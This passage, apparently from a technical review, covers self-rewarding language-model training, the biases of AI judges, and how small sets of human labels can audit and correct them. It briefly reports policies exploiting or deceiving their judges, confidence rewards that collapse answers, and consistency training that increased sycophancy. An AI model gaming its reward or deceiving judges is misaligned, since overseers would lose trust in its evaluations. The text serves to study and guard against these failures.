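However, responses more than doubled in length, and these win rates are not corrected for length. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain. The models also improved little in mathematics and logic, and between M1 and M3 the score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 57.5 to 53.1. The researchers conclude that the loop mainly taught the model to make better use of what it already knew.

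The judge improved by three points over the two rounds, although no new judging examples were added to training. Yuan and colleagues suggest that as a model gets better at following instructions, it also gets better at following the judging instructions. A survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, reports a close relationship between how well a model reasons and how well it judges, especially in maths and coding. This limits the loop, since a model will often misjudge problems it can't solve.

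Most of the judge's skill came from people. Training on the first judging examples, which were filtered by human rankings, had raised its agreement with human judgments from 65.1% to 78.7%. The researchers also used Claude 2 to compare saved versions of the model during training and decide when to stop. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a model relies only on its own verdicts.

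### Training the judge as well

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that this loop trains the model to write responses but not to judge them. If the model's judging doesn't improve as a side effect, the labels stop getting better and the model learns to exploit them.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tried to fix this by having the model judge its own judgements, in addition to writing and judging responses. DPO then trains the model on both the preferred responses and the preferred judgements. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B Instruct and compared the method with the original loop with a length control added.

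| Agreement with human rankings | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original loop with length control | 62.8% | 63.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 61.5% |
| Judging trained as well | 62.8% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |

Training the judge produced the best result in the table in round 2, but by round 4 the judge had returned to its starting level. One would expect this if the model that checks the judgements has the same blind spots as the model that made them.

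With length control, the average response was slightly shorter after four rounds of the original loop than at the start (1,539 against 1,568). But the MT-Bench score also fell slightly, from 8.12 to 8.03, because answers to the second question in each conversation got worse. One benchmark isn't enough to determine how much of the original gain came from length, but the result gives reason to doubt the figures that weren't corrected for it.

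Other variants change how the model judges. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge the individual steps of its reasoning instead of the whole solution. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) uses the reward implied by a DPO-trained policy, so the model doesn't have to write a verdict. In the third round, the length-corrected win rate fell both for this method and for a prompted self-judge trained for comparison. With a Llama 3 8B model, the self-judge's rate went from 20.3% to 21.8% and then to 16.9%. The researchers had used the same prompts in every round and suspected that new ones would have helped.

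Other methods try to make the labels more consistent. For example, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, describe work that keeps a model's rewards similar from one round to the next. This can remove random changes of verdict but not a steady bias. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for consistency as a general training goal, but say that it needs a second objective based on correct data or rewards. Without one, a model could, for example, meet the goal by giving the same reply to everything. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more sycophantic.

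### Why a model can learn from its own verdicts

The loop adds no outside information after the first round, so it isn't obvious that it should help. The usual explanation is that judging is easier than writing. A model that only occasionally writes a good story may still recognise the good one among several attempts, and training can make good stories more common.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a model judges well enough to improve on its own writing. It takes the average quality of the response the model picks from *N* of its own attempts and subtracts the average quality of a single attempt. The model judges well enough if the difference is positive.

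They tested this on short stories by Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model compared all its stories for a prompt in pairs and picked the one with the most wins. GPT-5.2 then compared the chosen stories with ordinary ones. The chosen stories won more than half the time even at *N* = 2, and their advantage grew with *N* and was larger for the bigger model. GPT-5.2 may share some of the smaller models' preferences, so this test alone doesn't show that readers would agree.

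For two attempts, the gap is the product of two quantities:

$$\text{gap} = \mu \times \nu$$

Here μ is the average difference in quality between two responses to the same prompt, and ν is how far above 50% the judge's accuracy is at picking the better one, with large differences in quality counting for more. If two stories typically differ by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the judge is right 70% of the time, the gap is 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.04. Under this formula, a loop can stop improving because the responses become too similar, because the judge can no longer tell them apart, or because the policy finds responses that the judge overrates, which makes ν negative.

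The researchers then used the gap for training, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. The trained models' win rate over their own starting models rose with size, from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. The smallest model gained little, which fits the earlier evidence that very small models judge poorly. For the 4-billion-parameter model, three professional annotators compared 500 pairs each and preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time. These human preferences are much stronger evidence than GPT-5.2's verdicts. The experiment supports the claim that a model can learn from its own judgement, but because the judge stayed the same, it does not show whether judge and policy can keep improving together.

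### When confidence is the reward

A simple model shows what happens when nothing outside the loop corrects it. Suppose the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. If the KL penalty measures distance from the previous round's model, the formula for the best policy becomes

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\log \pi_t(y)}{\beta}\right) = \pi_t(y)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

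With β = 2, each round raises every probability to the power 1.5 and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the model gives the two possible answers to a question probabilities of 60% and 40%, the odds are 1.5 to 1 at first and 1.5<sup>1.5</sup>, or 1.84, to 1 after one round, so the first answer rises to 65%. The table shows the first answer's probability over five rounds, both in this case and when the penalty always measures distance from the original model.

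| Reference model | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous round's model | 60% | 65% | 71% | 80% | 89% | 96% | 100% |
| Original model | 60% | 65% | 67% | 68% | 69% | 69% | 69% |

If the original model remains the reference, the new log-odds in each round equal the original log-odds plus half the current ones. They settle at twice the original value, which gives odds of 2.25 to 1. In general, if the penalty β is greater than 1, they settle at β/(β − 1) times the original value. If β is 1 or less, the favourite's probability rises towards 100% even though the reference never changes.

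This calculation doesn't depend on which answer is right. Suppose the model gives its most common answer to each question 60% of the time, and that answer is right on 70% of the questions. A single sampled answer is then right 54% of the time (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4), and the loop eventually raises this to 70%. If the most common answer is right on only 40% of the questions, accuracy falls from 48% to 40%. The loop replaces the model's range of answers with its most common one. A developer could get the same result without training by sampling many answers to each question and taking the most common.

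The process also reduces the variety in the answers the model learns from. When the model gives its favourite answer 60% of the time, two sampled answers differ 48% of the time. At 80% they differ 32% of the time, and at 99% only 2%. This rate equals μ from the previous formula if a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It shrinks towards zero whether the favourite is right or wrong.

A prompted judge is different because it can prefer an answer the model seldom gives. Suppose the model gives one of two answers 40% of the time, and the judge gives that answer a reward 0.5 higher than the other in every round. With β = 2 and the previous model as the reference, that answer's share rises to 46% after one round, 52% after two and 89% after ten. A prompted judge can therefore correct the model's usual mistake, or just as easily amplify a bias that rarely showed in the model's answers,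 such as a preference for its own style.

Updating the reference after each round also weakens the penalty. With a fixed judge, ten rounds at β = 2 end at exactly the same policy as one round at β = 0.2. A developer who updates the reference but keeps β constant therefore lets the policy move further from its starting point with each round.

### What the mathematical guarantee covers

Fu and colleagues give what they describe as the first rigorous guarantees for self-rewarding training. They analyze how well the loop above works when the model learns from only *n* sampled pairs in each round, with the log-probability as the reward and the previous model as the reference.

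Their analysis depends on a number κ, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely response. For the two-answer question, κ is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. It can be much larger for whole responses. If a model gives each token of its most likely 100-token response a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. With so little probability on any one response, a round may not collect enough samples to identify the most likely one reliably. The researchers prove that in some cases a single round must fail at a rate of at least about √(κ/*n*), ignoring a factor that depends on the number of possible models.

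Failure here means that the model's most likely response has a probability of one half or less. The threshold is one half because, at or below it, a model that always picks the most likely next token can miss its most likely response. Suppose one response starts with "Yes" and has a probability of 0.4, while two others start with "No" and have a probability of 0.3 each. The model starts with "No", which has a total probability of 0.6, and ends up with a response that has a probability of only 0.3.

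After *T* rounds, the chance that the favourite has a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\delta\gamma}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{cn}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,\big(1+\sqrt{cn}\big)^{T-1}}}\right)$$

where κ₀ is the value of κ for the starting model. The second term shrinks quickly as *T* grows, and the researchers conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor start.

The proof assumes that the model can represent the exact best policy. The model's most likely response must have a probability of at least *c* for every prompt in every round, and must exceed the second most likely by at least γ in log-probability. β must also be no larger than about 1/√*n*. With 10,000 pairs that is around 0.01, ignoring constants, and an exact update would then raise an answer's probability from 60% to almost 100% in one round. The theorem doesn't cover the example with β = 2, although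 that example moves in the same direction.

Repetition also helps less than it appears from the formula, because extra rounds can at most halve the bound. Since *c* is the lowest confidence in any round, including the start, κ₀ can't exceed 1/*c*, so the second term is never larger than the first.

The more serious limit is that the theorem proves only that the loop makes a model sure of its favourite response, which may be wrong. Fu and colleagues call the favourite the "optimal response", but it is optimal only by the model's own probabilities. A wrong answer whose probability rises from 60% to nearly 100% satisfies the guarantee as well as a right one does. The researchers acknowledge that the early rounds do not aim to match any outside preference. They also describe the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases, but the two-answer example shows that this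 claim goes too far.

### Rewards that help and then fail

Experiments with confidence rewards follow this pattern of early gains and later failure. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems. They tried four rewards based on the model's confidence, including the log-probability of the response divided by its length. For comparison, they trained another copy with rewards from running the programs on real tests. None of the runs used a KL penalty.

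On new programming problems, training with the best of four rewards based on the model's own confidence reached 16.6% accuracy at step 30. Training on real tests reached 15.4% at step 100, so for a short time the model's confidence was as useful as the tests. Results for all four confidence rewards then levelled off or declined, and the worst was at 9.3% by step 200.

Responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100. With real tests, they stayed at around 5,300. Short responses earned higher confidence scores, so the models stopped working through the problems. They also repeated themselves more. Yuan's models had instead drifted towards longer responses. The loop magnifies whatever preference its reward contains, so length can move in either direction.

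The models' answers also became less varied. In one run, the share of competition maths problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 76.7% to 60.0% between steps 80 and 105. Average performance was not improving over those steps, so the fall does not seem to be just the loss of some lucky successes that would come with greater consistency.

Jin and colleagues found that the number of samples and the temperature affected how fast the collapse came but did not prevent it. They also tried confidence rewards as a warm-up before training on real tests and saw no significant benefit. They advise obtaining real tests where possible and otherwise using confidence rewards only early in training.

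### Amplified opinions

An amplified preference is harder to notice on questions of opinion, because it doesn't cause any test to fail. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single pass of training exaggerates an imbalance in its data. They used survey questions on which the majority answers of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, differ, and varied the share of training examples that followed each group. They trained three models by imitation, in some cases followed by DPO, reinforcement learning or both.

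Every combination amplified the imbalance on questions the training data covered. If 70% of the examples followed one group, for instance, the model gave that group's answer on more than 70% of the questions. The amplification was strong after imitation alone and when DPO came last, and weakest when reinforcement learning came last. Having the model reason before answering reduced the amplification.

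The labels in this experiment came from surveys, so it didn't test self-judging, but it suggests how such a loop could go wrong. If the exaggerated answers became the labels for the next round, and that round amplified them again, a modest majority could become unanimity after a few rounds. DPO, which self-rewarding training generally uses, was also poor at correcting a model that already favoured one group. DPO on perfectly balanced data left the model close to where it was, and removing a strong preference took a clear majority of examples from the other side. Training the model to imitate a balanced set of answers removed the preference.

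### The difference from model collapse

Model collapse is a different process, though people sometimes use the term for all of this. It happens when developers train each new model on text from the previous one without selecting the better responses. Chance causes it, and errors in fitting the text make it worse. If 1% of a model's responses are of one kind and the next model learns from 100 responses chosen at random, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains none of that kind. A model that copied such a sample exactly would never write that kind of response.

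In the two-answer question, plain copying keeps the 60% answer at 60% on average after every round. Random variation eventually pushes it to 100% in six runs out of ten and to zero in the rest, though larger samples slow this down. In the log-probability loop, the same answer goes to 100% every time, even with unlimited samples, because the reward always pushes in the same direction. Collecting more of the model's own text therefore helps against model collapse but doesn't correct a biased judge.

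Selection also makes it possible for self-rewarding training to improve a model. When Yuan and colleagues added the highest-scoring responses as examples to imitate, the model did not get better. It improved only when they trained it on preference pairs, which also include responses to avoid.

### Loops that kept improving

The longest successful run in these experiments, by Motwani and colleagues, was still improving after 1,000 steps. Its judge compared the policy's responses in pairs, and each response's reward was the share of comparisons it won. This reward can't rise for all responses at once, so the policy has no fixed score to push upwards. The judge also used a rubric that started with one criterion, whether the story followed the prompt, and gained another every 100 steps. The newest criterion always counted for half the reward.

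The researchers trained separate models on single criteria before choosing 100 steps. Each model's stories kept improving on its criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. Adding a new criterion at that point changes the target before the policy has had much time to exploit the old one.

For comparison, they trained a model with the whole rubric from the start and a separate score for each response. Its reward kept rising, but its stories stopped improving after a few hundred steps. It repeated phrases more often than the untrained model did, and some stories contained stray tokens, in one case a string of symbols where a number of years should have been. Its entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words, fell to 73% of the starting value, compared with 93% for the new method.

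On stories, most of the gain came from comparing pairs. With pairs and a fixed rubric, the model beat its starting version 69.6% of the time on the main benchmark, against 73.9% for the full method. On health questions, the growing rubric mattered more, probably because a judge can check directly whether an answer lists a drug's side effects and so needs a comparison less. A KL penalty kept the model from learning much, reducing its win rate on stories to 50.5%.

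Human input also entered this loop through the rubric. The researchers wrote its 13 criteria for stories, and the judge never changed, so the policy could not gradually redefine what counted as good. Known answers served the same purpose in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment. The last criterion was added at step 1,200 and training ended at step 1,300, about when quality would be expected to start falling, based on the single-criterion evidence.

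## Using a small number of human labels to check and correct

When there are no known answers to check a judge against, a developer can have people label a small share of the response pairs. The developer can then use those labels to find where the judge goes wrong, correct the results that depend on it, and help decide when to stop training.

### Auditing the judge

An audit compares the judge's choices with people's choices on a random sample of the pairs it labelled. The sample has to be random because a hand-picked set of interesting or difficult pairs would give the wrong error rate for the whole dataset. To estimate an agreement rate *p* to within a margin *e* at 95% confidence, the developer needs about

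$$\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

pairs. For agreement of about 75% and a margin of 3 points, that is 1.96² × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.03², or about 800. A margin of 5 points needs only about 290. These numbers apply to each category the developer wants to measure separately, so an audit of six kinds of task to within 3 points needs about 4,800 pairs.

Many published checks are much smaller. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), eight people compared 96 pairs of conversations and called 39 of them ties. Their choice matched the judge's ranking on 41 of the other 57 pairs, or 72%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 59% to 82%, so the judge could be mediocre or very good. With ties that common, a developer would have to collect about 1,350 comparisons to get 800 usable ones.

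How ties are counted can also change the measured agreement. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that a person and a judge agreed exactly on 64 of 100 pairs. Agreement rose to 81% when the researchers gave partial credit for near-agreement, such as when the person called a tie and the judge scored the two responses slightly differently. The person and the judge chose opposite winners on only three pairs. Developers should therefore decide how to count ties before seeing the results, and report opposite choices separately.

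Raters should also work blind, because knowing the judge's verdict could influence theirs. In the audit in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), raters did not see the model names, training methods or automatic scores. They saw a reference answer and two anonymous responses, and could choose either response, call a tie, or mark the pair as bad or impossible to judge. Their instructions were to put correctness first and to consider length, fluency and formatting only when the responses were otherwise equal.

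### What an audit by task can reveal

In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo label responses to Chinese and English prompts, then had people check 500 pairs from each main category. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 Turbo's choice was right, excluding ties, before and after the researchers changed the labelling method.

| Category | Original method | Staged method |
|---|---|---|
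| Open questions | 78% | 78% |
| Maths | 56% | 80% |
| Multiple choice | 48% | 82% |
| Reasoning, reading comprehension and summaries | 57% | 57% |
| All | 59% | 68% |

This judge did no better than chance on multiple-choice questions, but an audit of open questions alone would have made it look adequate. It tended to reward detail and attractive style even when the answer was wrong.

The researchers responded by labelling maths and multiple-choice questions in stages. The judge first checked each final answer against a known one. A correct response automatically beat a wrong one, and two wrong responses counted as a tie, which had no effect on the reward model. The judge compared the reasoning only when both answers were correct. This raised the cost of labelling a prompt with nine responses from ¥0.32 to only ¥0.35, but it did not help with categories that lacked known answers.

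The difference in label quality was visible only in the comparison with people. The two reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out labels, 85.0% for the one trained on the original labels and 85.7% for the one trained on the staged labels. Each was tested against labels from its own judge, so a reward model that had learned the judge's mistakes was scored as correct when it repeated them.

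### Correcting an estimate

An audit can also correct a figure calculated from AI labels. Suppose a judge has labelled 100,000 pairs and picked the longer response in 68% of them. In a separate random sample of 800 pairs, the judge picks the longer response 70% of the time and people pick it 60% of the time. The judge is 10 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate of people's preference for the longer response is 68 − 10 = 58%. This is lower than the 60% from the human labels alone because the sample, by chance, had a slightly larger share of pairs in which the judge picks the longer response.

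Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents it as an alternative to building a better judge. The method measures the judge's bias against human labels and subtracts it. The result is unbiased however bad the judge is, as long as the human sample is random.

A bad judge still makes the estimate less precise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of the corrected figure, which can be written as

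$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{d-(p-\theta)^2}{m}$$

where *n* is the number of pairs that only the judge labelled, *m* is the number that people labelled too, *p* and θ are the shares of pairs in which the judge and people pick the longer response, and *d* is the share on which they disagree. More AI labels shrink only the first term. With 100,000 of them, that term is already negligible, and nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 800 human labels.

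An estimate from the human labels alone would have a variance of θ(1 − θ)/*m*, so the correction helps only if the judge disagrees with people rarely enough. The table gives the 95% margins for the example above, with *p* at 68% and θ at 58%.

| Judge and people disagree on | Human labels alone | Plain correction | Tuned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% of pairs | ±3.4 points | ±2.3 | ±2.2 |
| 25% | ±3.4 | ±3.4 | ±3.0 |
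| 40% | ±3.4 | ±4.3 | ±3.4 |

When the AI judge disagrees with human labels 25% of the time, which is typical for preference labels, the plain correction with 100,000 AI labels does no better than using the human labels alone, and at 40% disagreement it does worse.

The tuned correction avoids this loss by using only part of the judge's information. It starts from the human figure of 60% and adds λ times the difference between the judge's two figures (68% − 70%). Setting λ to 1 gives the plain correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. At 25% disagreement, the best value is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 59%. The 800 human labels are then as informative as about 1,040 would be without the judge, which is a small saving.

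Even with a recent judge, the plain correction can give a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.3% of pairs in a dataset of model comparisons. The paper estimates the win rate of one older model, GPT-4-1106-Preview, which people preferred in about 76% of its 5,360 comparisons. If GPT-5.2 disagreed with people as often on those comparisons as in the full dataset, the plain correction with *m* human labels would have a variance of at least 0.216/*m*, compared with 0.182/*m* for the human labels alone.

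An older method uses the judge's error rates directly. Suppose that in the sample of 800, the judge picks the longer response in 95% of the pairs where people did, and the shorter one in 67.5% of the pairs where people did. The judge picks the longer response in 68% of the full set, so the method estimates that people would do so in (0.68 + 0.675 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.675 − 1), or about 57%. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples this method is less precise than the plain correction. It is also unstable when the judge is close to guessing, because the denominator approaches zero.

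### Correcting the training signal

As with the length regression, correcting a win rate doesn't correct the training labels. Xia and colleagues therefore apply the same subtraction to the training loss. They treat bias as any difference between the probability that people prefer a response and the probability that the judge does, so the developer doesn't need to know whether the cause is length, tone or something else.

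Their first method, debiased DPO, minimises

$$L_{\text{judge}}(\text{AI-labelled pairs})-\Big[L_{\text{judge}}(\text{human-labelled pairs})-L_{\text{people}}(\text{human-labelled pairs})\Big]$$

where each *L* is the average DPO loss and the subscript gives the source of the labels. The judge also labels the pairs that people labelled. When it agrees with them, the two losses in the brackets cancel and the pair has no effect.

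When the judge and the human disagree, let *h* be the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss for the response the judge chose. The loss is −log σ(*h*) with the judge's label and −log σ(−*h*) with the human label, and the first minus the second is −*h*. Subtracting this difference adds *h* to the total loss, which training lowers by making the judge's choice less likely relative to the human's. Unlike the ordinary DPO loss, this term pushes *h* down equally hard however low it gets, so a policy flexible enough to treat each disputed pair separately could reduce the loss without limit. This can't happen under the theory's assumption that rewards are bounded, but a developer would have to watch for it in practice.

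The human-labelled responses may also come from a different model than the AI-labelled ones. The method therefore weights each disputed pair by how much more likely the model that wrote the AI-labelled responses was to write those two responses than the model that actually wrote them. If it was twice as likely to write each one, the pair counts four times.

Xia and colleagues prove that the trained policy's expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount of the order of

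$$\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left(\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}}+\sqrt{\nu}\,\lVert\hat w-w\rVert\right)$$

*N* and *n* are now the numbers of AI-labelled and human-labelled pairs, *v* measures how flexible the set of possible policies is, ν is the rate of disagreement between the judge and people, and the last term covers errors in the weights. If the judge disagrees with people on 25% of pairs, ν halves the second term, which seems to make each human label as useful as four. But such bounds leave out constant factors, and the same disagreement rate gave no gain in the simpler win-rate calculation.

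The quantity ε is a bigger problem. The proof assumes that the reference model gives every response a probability of at least ε, but long responses have tiny probabilities. If a 100-token response has a probability of 1 in 38,000, ε can be no larger than that, so dividing by ε multiplies the bound by at least 38,000. The guarantee describes how the error shrinks as the amount of data grows, but it gives almost no information about the size of the error in a real language model.

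The second method, debiased IPO, drops the assumption that one hidden score explains every preference. The judge compares the current policy's responses with the reference model's, and the human-labelled pairs supply a correction that the researchers reweight as the policy changes. It doesn't need a minimum probability for each response, but the human-labelled pairs must still cover the kinds of response the policy writes. Over-optimisation is likely to break that coverage, because it moves the policy towards responses that were rare when people labelled the pairs. The proof that this method beats human labels alone also assumes that the estimated preference probabilities approach people's as the data grow. A fixed judge with a lasting bias doesn't satisfy that assumption by itself.

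### Experiments with corrected training

To test debiased DPO, the researchers took datasets with preference labels, flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate a poor judge, and restored the original labels on 20% of the pairs. They compared their method with ordinary DPO on the mixed labels and with DPO on all the original labels. In another test, a small Qwen 3 model supplied the AI labels and a larger one stood in for human labelers. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs. The table shows win rates, which are comparable only within a row.

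| Task | DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on all original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, small model as judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction clearly beats combining both kinds of label in one dataset. However, the method is meant to remove bias, and randomly flipped labels only add noise. Only the last row uses a judge with its own biases, and there the correction closed a smaller share of the gap. Models also did all the scoring, including a sentiment classifier for the film reviews.

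A more important omission is a policy trained only on the 20% of pairs with restored labels. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the AI labels contributed anything. For a simple win rate, a judge with 40% disagreement made the plain correction less precise than the human labels alone, and the same could be true here. In tests of debiased IPO, giving the human labels extra weight raised its win rate on summaries from 71.7% to 77.6%, which hints at the same problem.

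Lee and colleagues trained a summary reward model on both human labels and PaLM 2's labels, without correcting the AI labels, and compared the result with using human labels alone. People preferred the mixed-label policy to the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the human-label policy (61% and 67% at equal length). In a direct comparison, the mixed-label policy won 48% of the time. Neither difference was statistically significant, so adding AI labels brought no visible gain.

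This result comes from a single mixture, on a task where the developer already had a full set of human labels. Lee and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, collecting far more AI labels than human ones, or training on AI labels first and then having people compare the improved policy's responses. The second approach would put the human labels where they would most improve the reward model. The better reward models that Driss and colleagues trained on mixed labels also learned a weight for each example, and this weighting may matter more than the mixture.

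### Sending selected pairs to people

People's time is limited, so a developer may want to use it on the pairs that the judge probably got wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, find such pairs with a reward model:

1. A judge labels the whole dataset, and the researchers train a reward model on its labels.
2. They rank the pairs by how much higher the reward model scores the response the judge chose. A negative difference means that the reward model contradicts the label it was trained on.
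3. They keep the labels at the top of the ranking, reverse those at the very bottom without asking anyone, and send people a selection of the doubtful ones above that.
4. They train a new reward model on the improved labels and repeat.

Xu and colleagues report that this method took 6% to 7% of the human work to match labels made entirely by people, on a summary dataset and a dialogue dataset. They also report that policies trained on the resulting labels did better than policies trained on the full set of human labels.

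The method is good at finding inconsistent mistakes, but a consistent bias is much harder to find this way. If the judge always picks the longer response, the reward model will learn to do the same, and it will agree most confidently with the judge on the pairs where length decided the label. Those errors end up at the top of the ranking, where the method accepts the judge's labels. People check a sample from the top, but it contains less than 0.1% of the data. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, that is fewer than 100 pairs, which is enough to reveal a complete misunderstanding of the task but not a moderate bias.

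*AURA* (2026) uses the pairs people have already reviewed to estimate how likely the judge is to agree with people on each remaining pair. It then chooses more pairs for review within a fixed budget and updates its estimates as new human verdicts come in. Because it learns from these verdicts, it could in principle detect a consistent bias in the judge, but only if some of the reviewed pairs expose that bias.

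Statistical theory also supports selecting pairs. Liu and colleagues explain that, other things being equal, the information a label provides about the reward is proportional to *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the predicted probability that the first response wins. That is 0.25 for an even contest and about 0.01 when *q* is 0.99, so a label on an evenly matched pair provides about 25 times as much information. But this calculation depends on *q* being accurate. If an overconfident reward model puts *q* too close to 0 or 1, the pair will never be sent to a human.

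A sample that favors hard pairs also can't be used directly to estimate the judge's overall error rate. Suppose a dataset has 2,000 hard pairs, on which the judge is wrong 40% of the time, and 8,000 easy ones, on which it is wrong 10% of the time. Its overall error rate is 16%. If people review half the hard pairs and 5% of the easy ones, they will find about 440 errors in 1,400 pairs, an apparent error rate of 31%. To recover the correct figure, the developer must weight each pair by the inverse of its chance of selection, counting each hard pair twice and each easy pair 20 times. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) builds such weights into its estimates. Weights can't correct for pairs that had no chance of selection, so a routing scheme should always send people a few random pairs from those it would otherwise leave to the judge.

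Human labels can also go into the judge's prompt. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the judges followed nearly the same guidelines as the human annotators, and the prompt for each new pair included up to eight labelled pairs retrieved from a trusted set. Any pair used this way has to stay out of the audit, since the judge has already been given its label.

### Deciding when to stop

Training changes the responses the policy writes, so an audit done beforehand goes out of date. After each round of training, the developer needs new human labels on the current policy's responses.

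Developers can check each new policy by having the judge that supplied the training labels, an unrelated judge, and people compare it with the starting policy on the same prompts. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) similarly separates its judges, using a Qwen model to label the training data and a Llama model to label the test data. If the policy's win rate keeps rising with the training judge but levels off or falls with the unrelated judge and with people, the policy is probably fitting the training judge's particular preferences, and the developer should return to an earlier version.

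The gap between the judge's win rate and the human win rate can widen even when the policy isn't exploiting the judge. Suppose the judge is accurate but people choose the wrong response at random 20% of the time. A policy that is better on 60% of prompts gets a 60% win rate from the judge and 56% from people. After more training, a policy that is better on 80% of prompts gets 80% and 68%. The gap has grown from 4 points to 12 even though the policy improved. Whether the human win rate rises or falls matters more than the size of the gap, and the clearest reason to stop training is a gap that widens while the human win rate falls.

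Small changes in the gap may also be due to chance. With 800 comparisons in a round and 25% disagreement, the gap has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The change between two rounds with separate samples has a margin of about 5 points, so a rise from 4 points to 7 isn't enough to act on.

A human win rate can be misleading. Li and colleagues asked raters in the HRLAIF experiment which of two responses was better and whether each response met the basic requirements of being honest, harmless and helpful. The table shows results for the policy trained on the original, less accurate labels.

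| Stage of training | Preferred to the starting policy | Satisfactory responses |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| Early | 51.5% | 62.5% |
| Middle | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| Late | 54.4% | 54.6% |

By the middle of training, people preferred the new policy even though fewer of its responses were satisfactory. It had improved the style and detail of answers that were already good but added mistakes to others. This decline did not show in the reward, which rose throughout, but it did show in the average score on four standard tests of knowledge, maths and programming, which fell from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 training steps. A policy trained on the staged labels scored 47.3 at the same point.

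The human test had only 240 prompts, so the fall from 62.9% to 58.3% is a difference of 11 responses and could be partly chance. By the late stage the fall was 20 responses, and scores on the standard tests also fell. The staged method's reported improvement to 65.0% is a difference of five responses, too few to establish a gain.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge's win rate rises, the others don't | The policy is exploiting that judge | Read the responses on which the two judges disagree |
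| Both judges' win rates rise, people's doesn't | The judges share a bias, or raters are missing a real improvement | Have specialists examine a sample |
| People's win rate rises, satisfaction or test scores fall | Better style is hiding errors | Check the facts in winning responses |
| All win rates rise, but people's more slowly | Human labels are noisier | Have several people label the same pairs |
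| Agreement falls in one category | The judge can't assess that task, or the criterion is unclear | Audit more pairs from that category |

The second row needs particular care because a policy can fool several judges at once, as Liu, Yu and colleagues' deceptive policies did.

If a developer chooses the policy from the training round with the highest human win rate, that win rate tends to overstate how good the policy is. For example, if five policies are equally good and each measured win rate has a standard error of 2 points, the highest will be about 2.3 points too high on average. The developer should measure the chosen policy again on new prompts before reporting how good it is.

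### When the human labels are wrong

All these corrections treat the human labels as correct. The corrected 58% estimates what the same raters would have chosen across the whole dataset. If the raters prefer length for its own sake, the correction reproduces that preference.

Tired raters may start choosing by length or first impressions. Repeating a few pairs later in a session can detect this, as can comparing agreement at the start and end of a shift. Long sessions with distressing material might also push many raters' choices in the same direction, though this is still a hypothesis. If so, averaging their choices wouldn't remove the effect.

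Differences between raters are easier to handle if the developer records who labelled what. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the reward gap between two responses by a reliability factor for each rater. With a gap of 1, a rater with a factor of 2 picks the better response 88% of the time, and one with a factor of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. But a rater may be reliable on recipes and not on contract law, so some newer methods let reliability vary by topic and choose the rater and the pair of responses together.

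A majority vote works only when most raters can see the error. If only 40% of raters notice a technical error and the rest prefer the response that contains it, a majority of three picks the better response only 35% of the time. Adding more similar raters makes the label even less likely to be correct, and a correction based on that label could penalise a model judge that had noticed the error.

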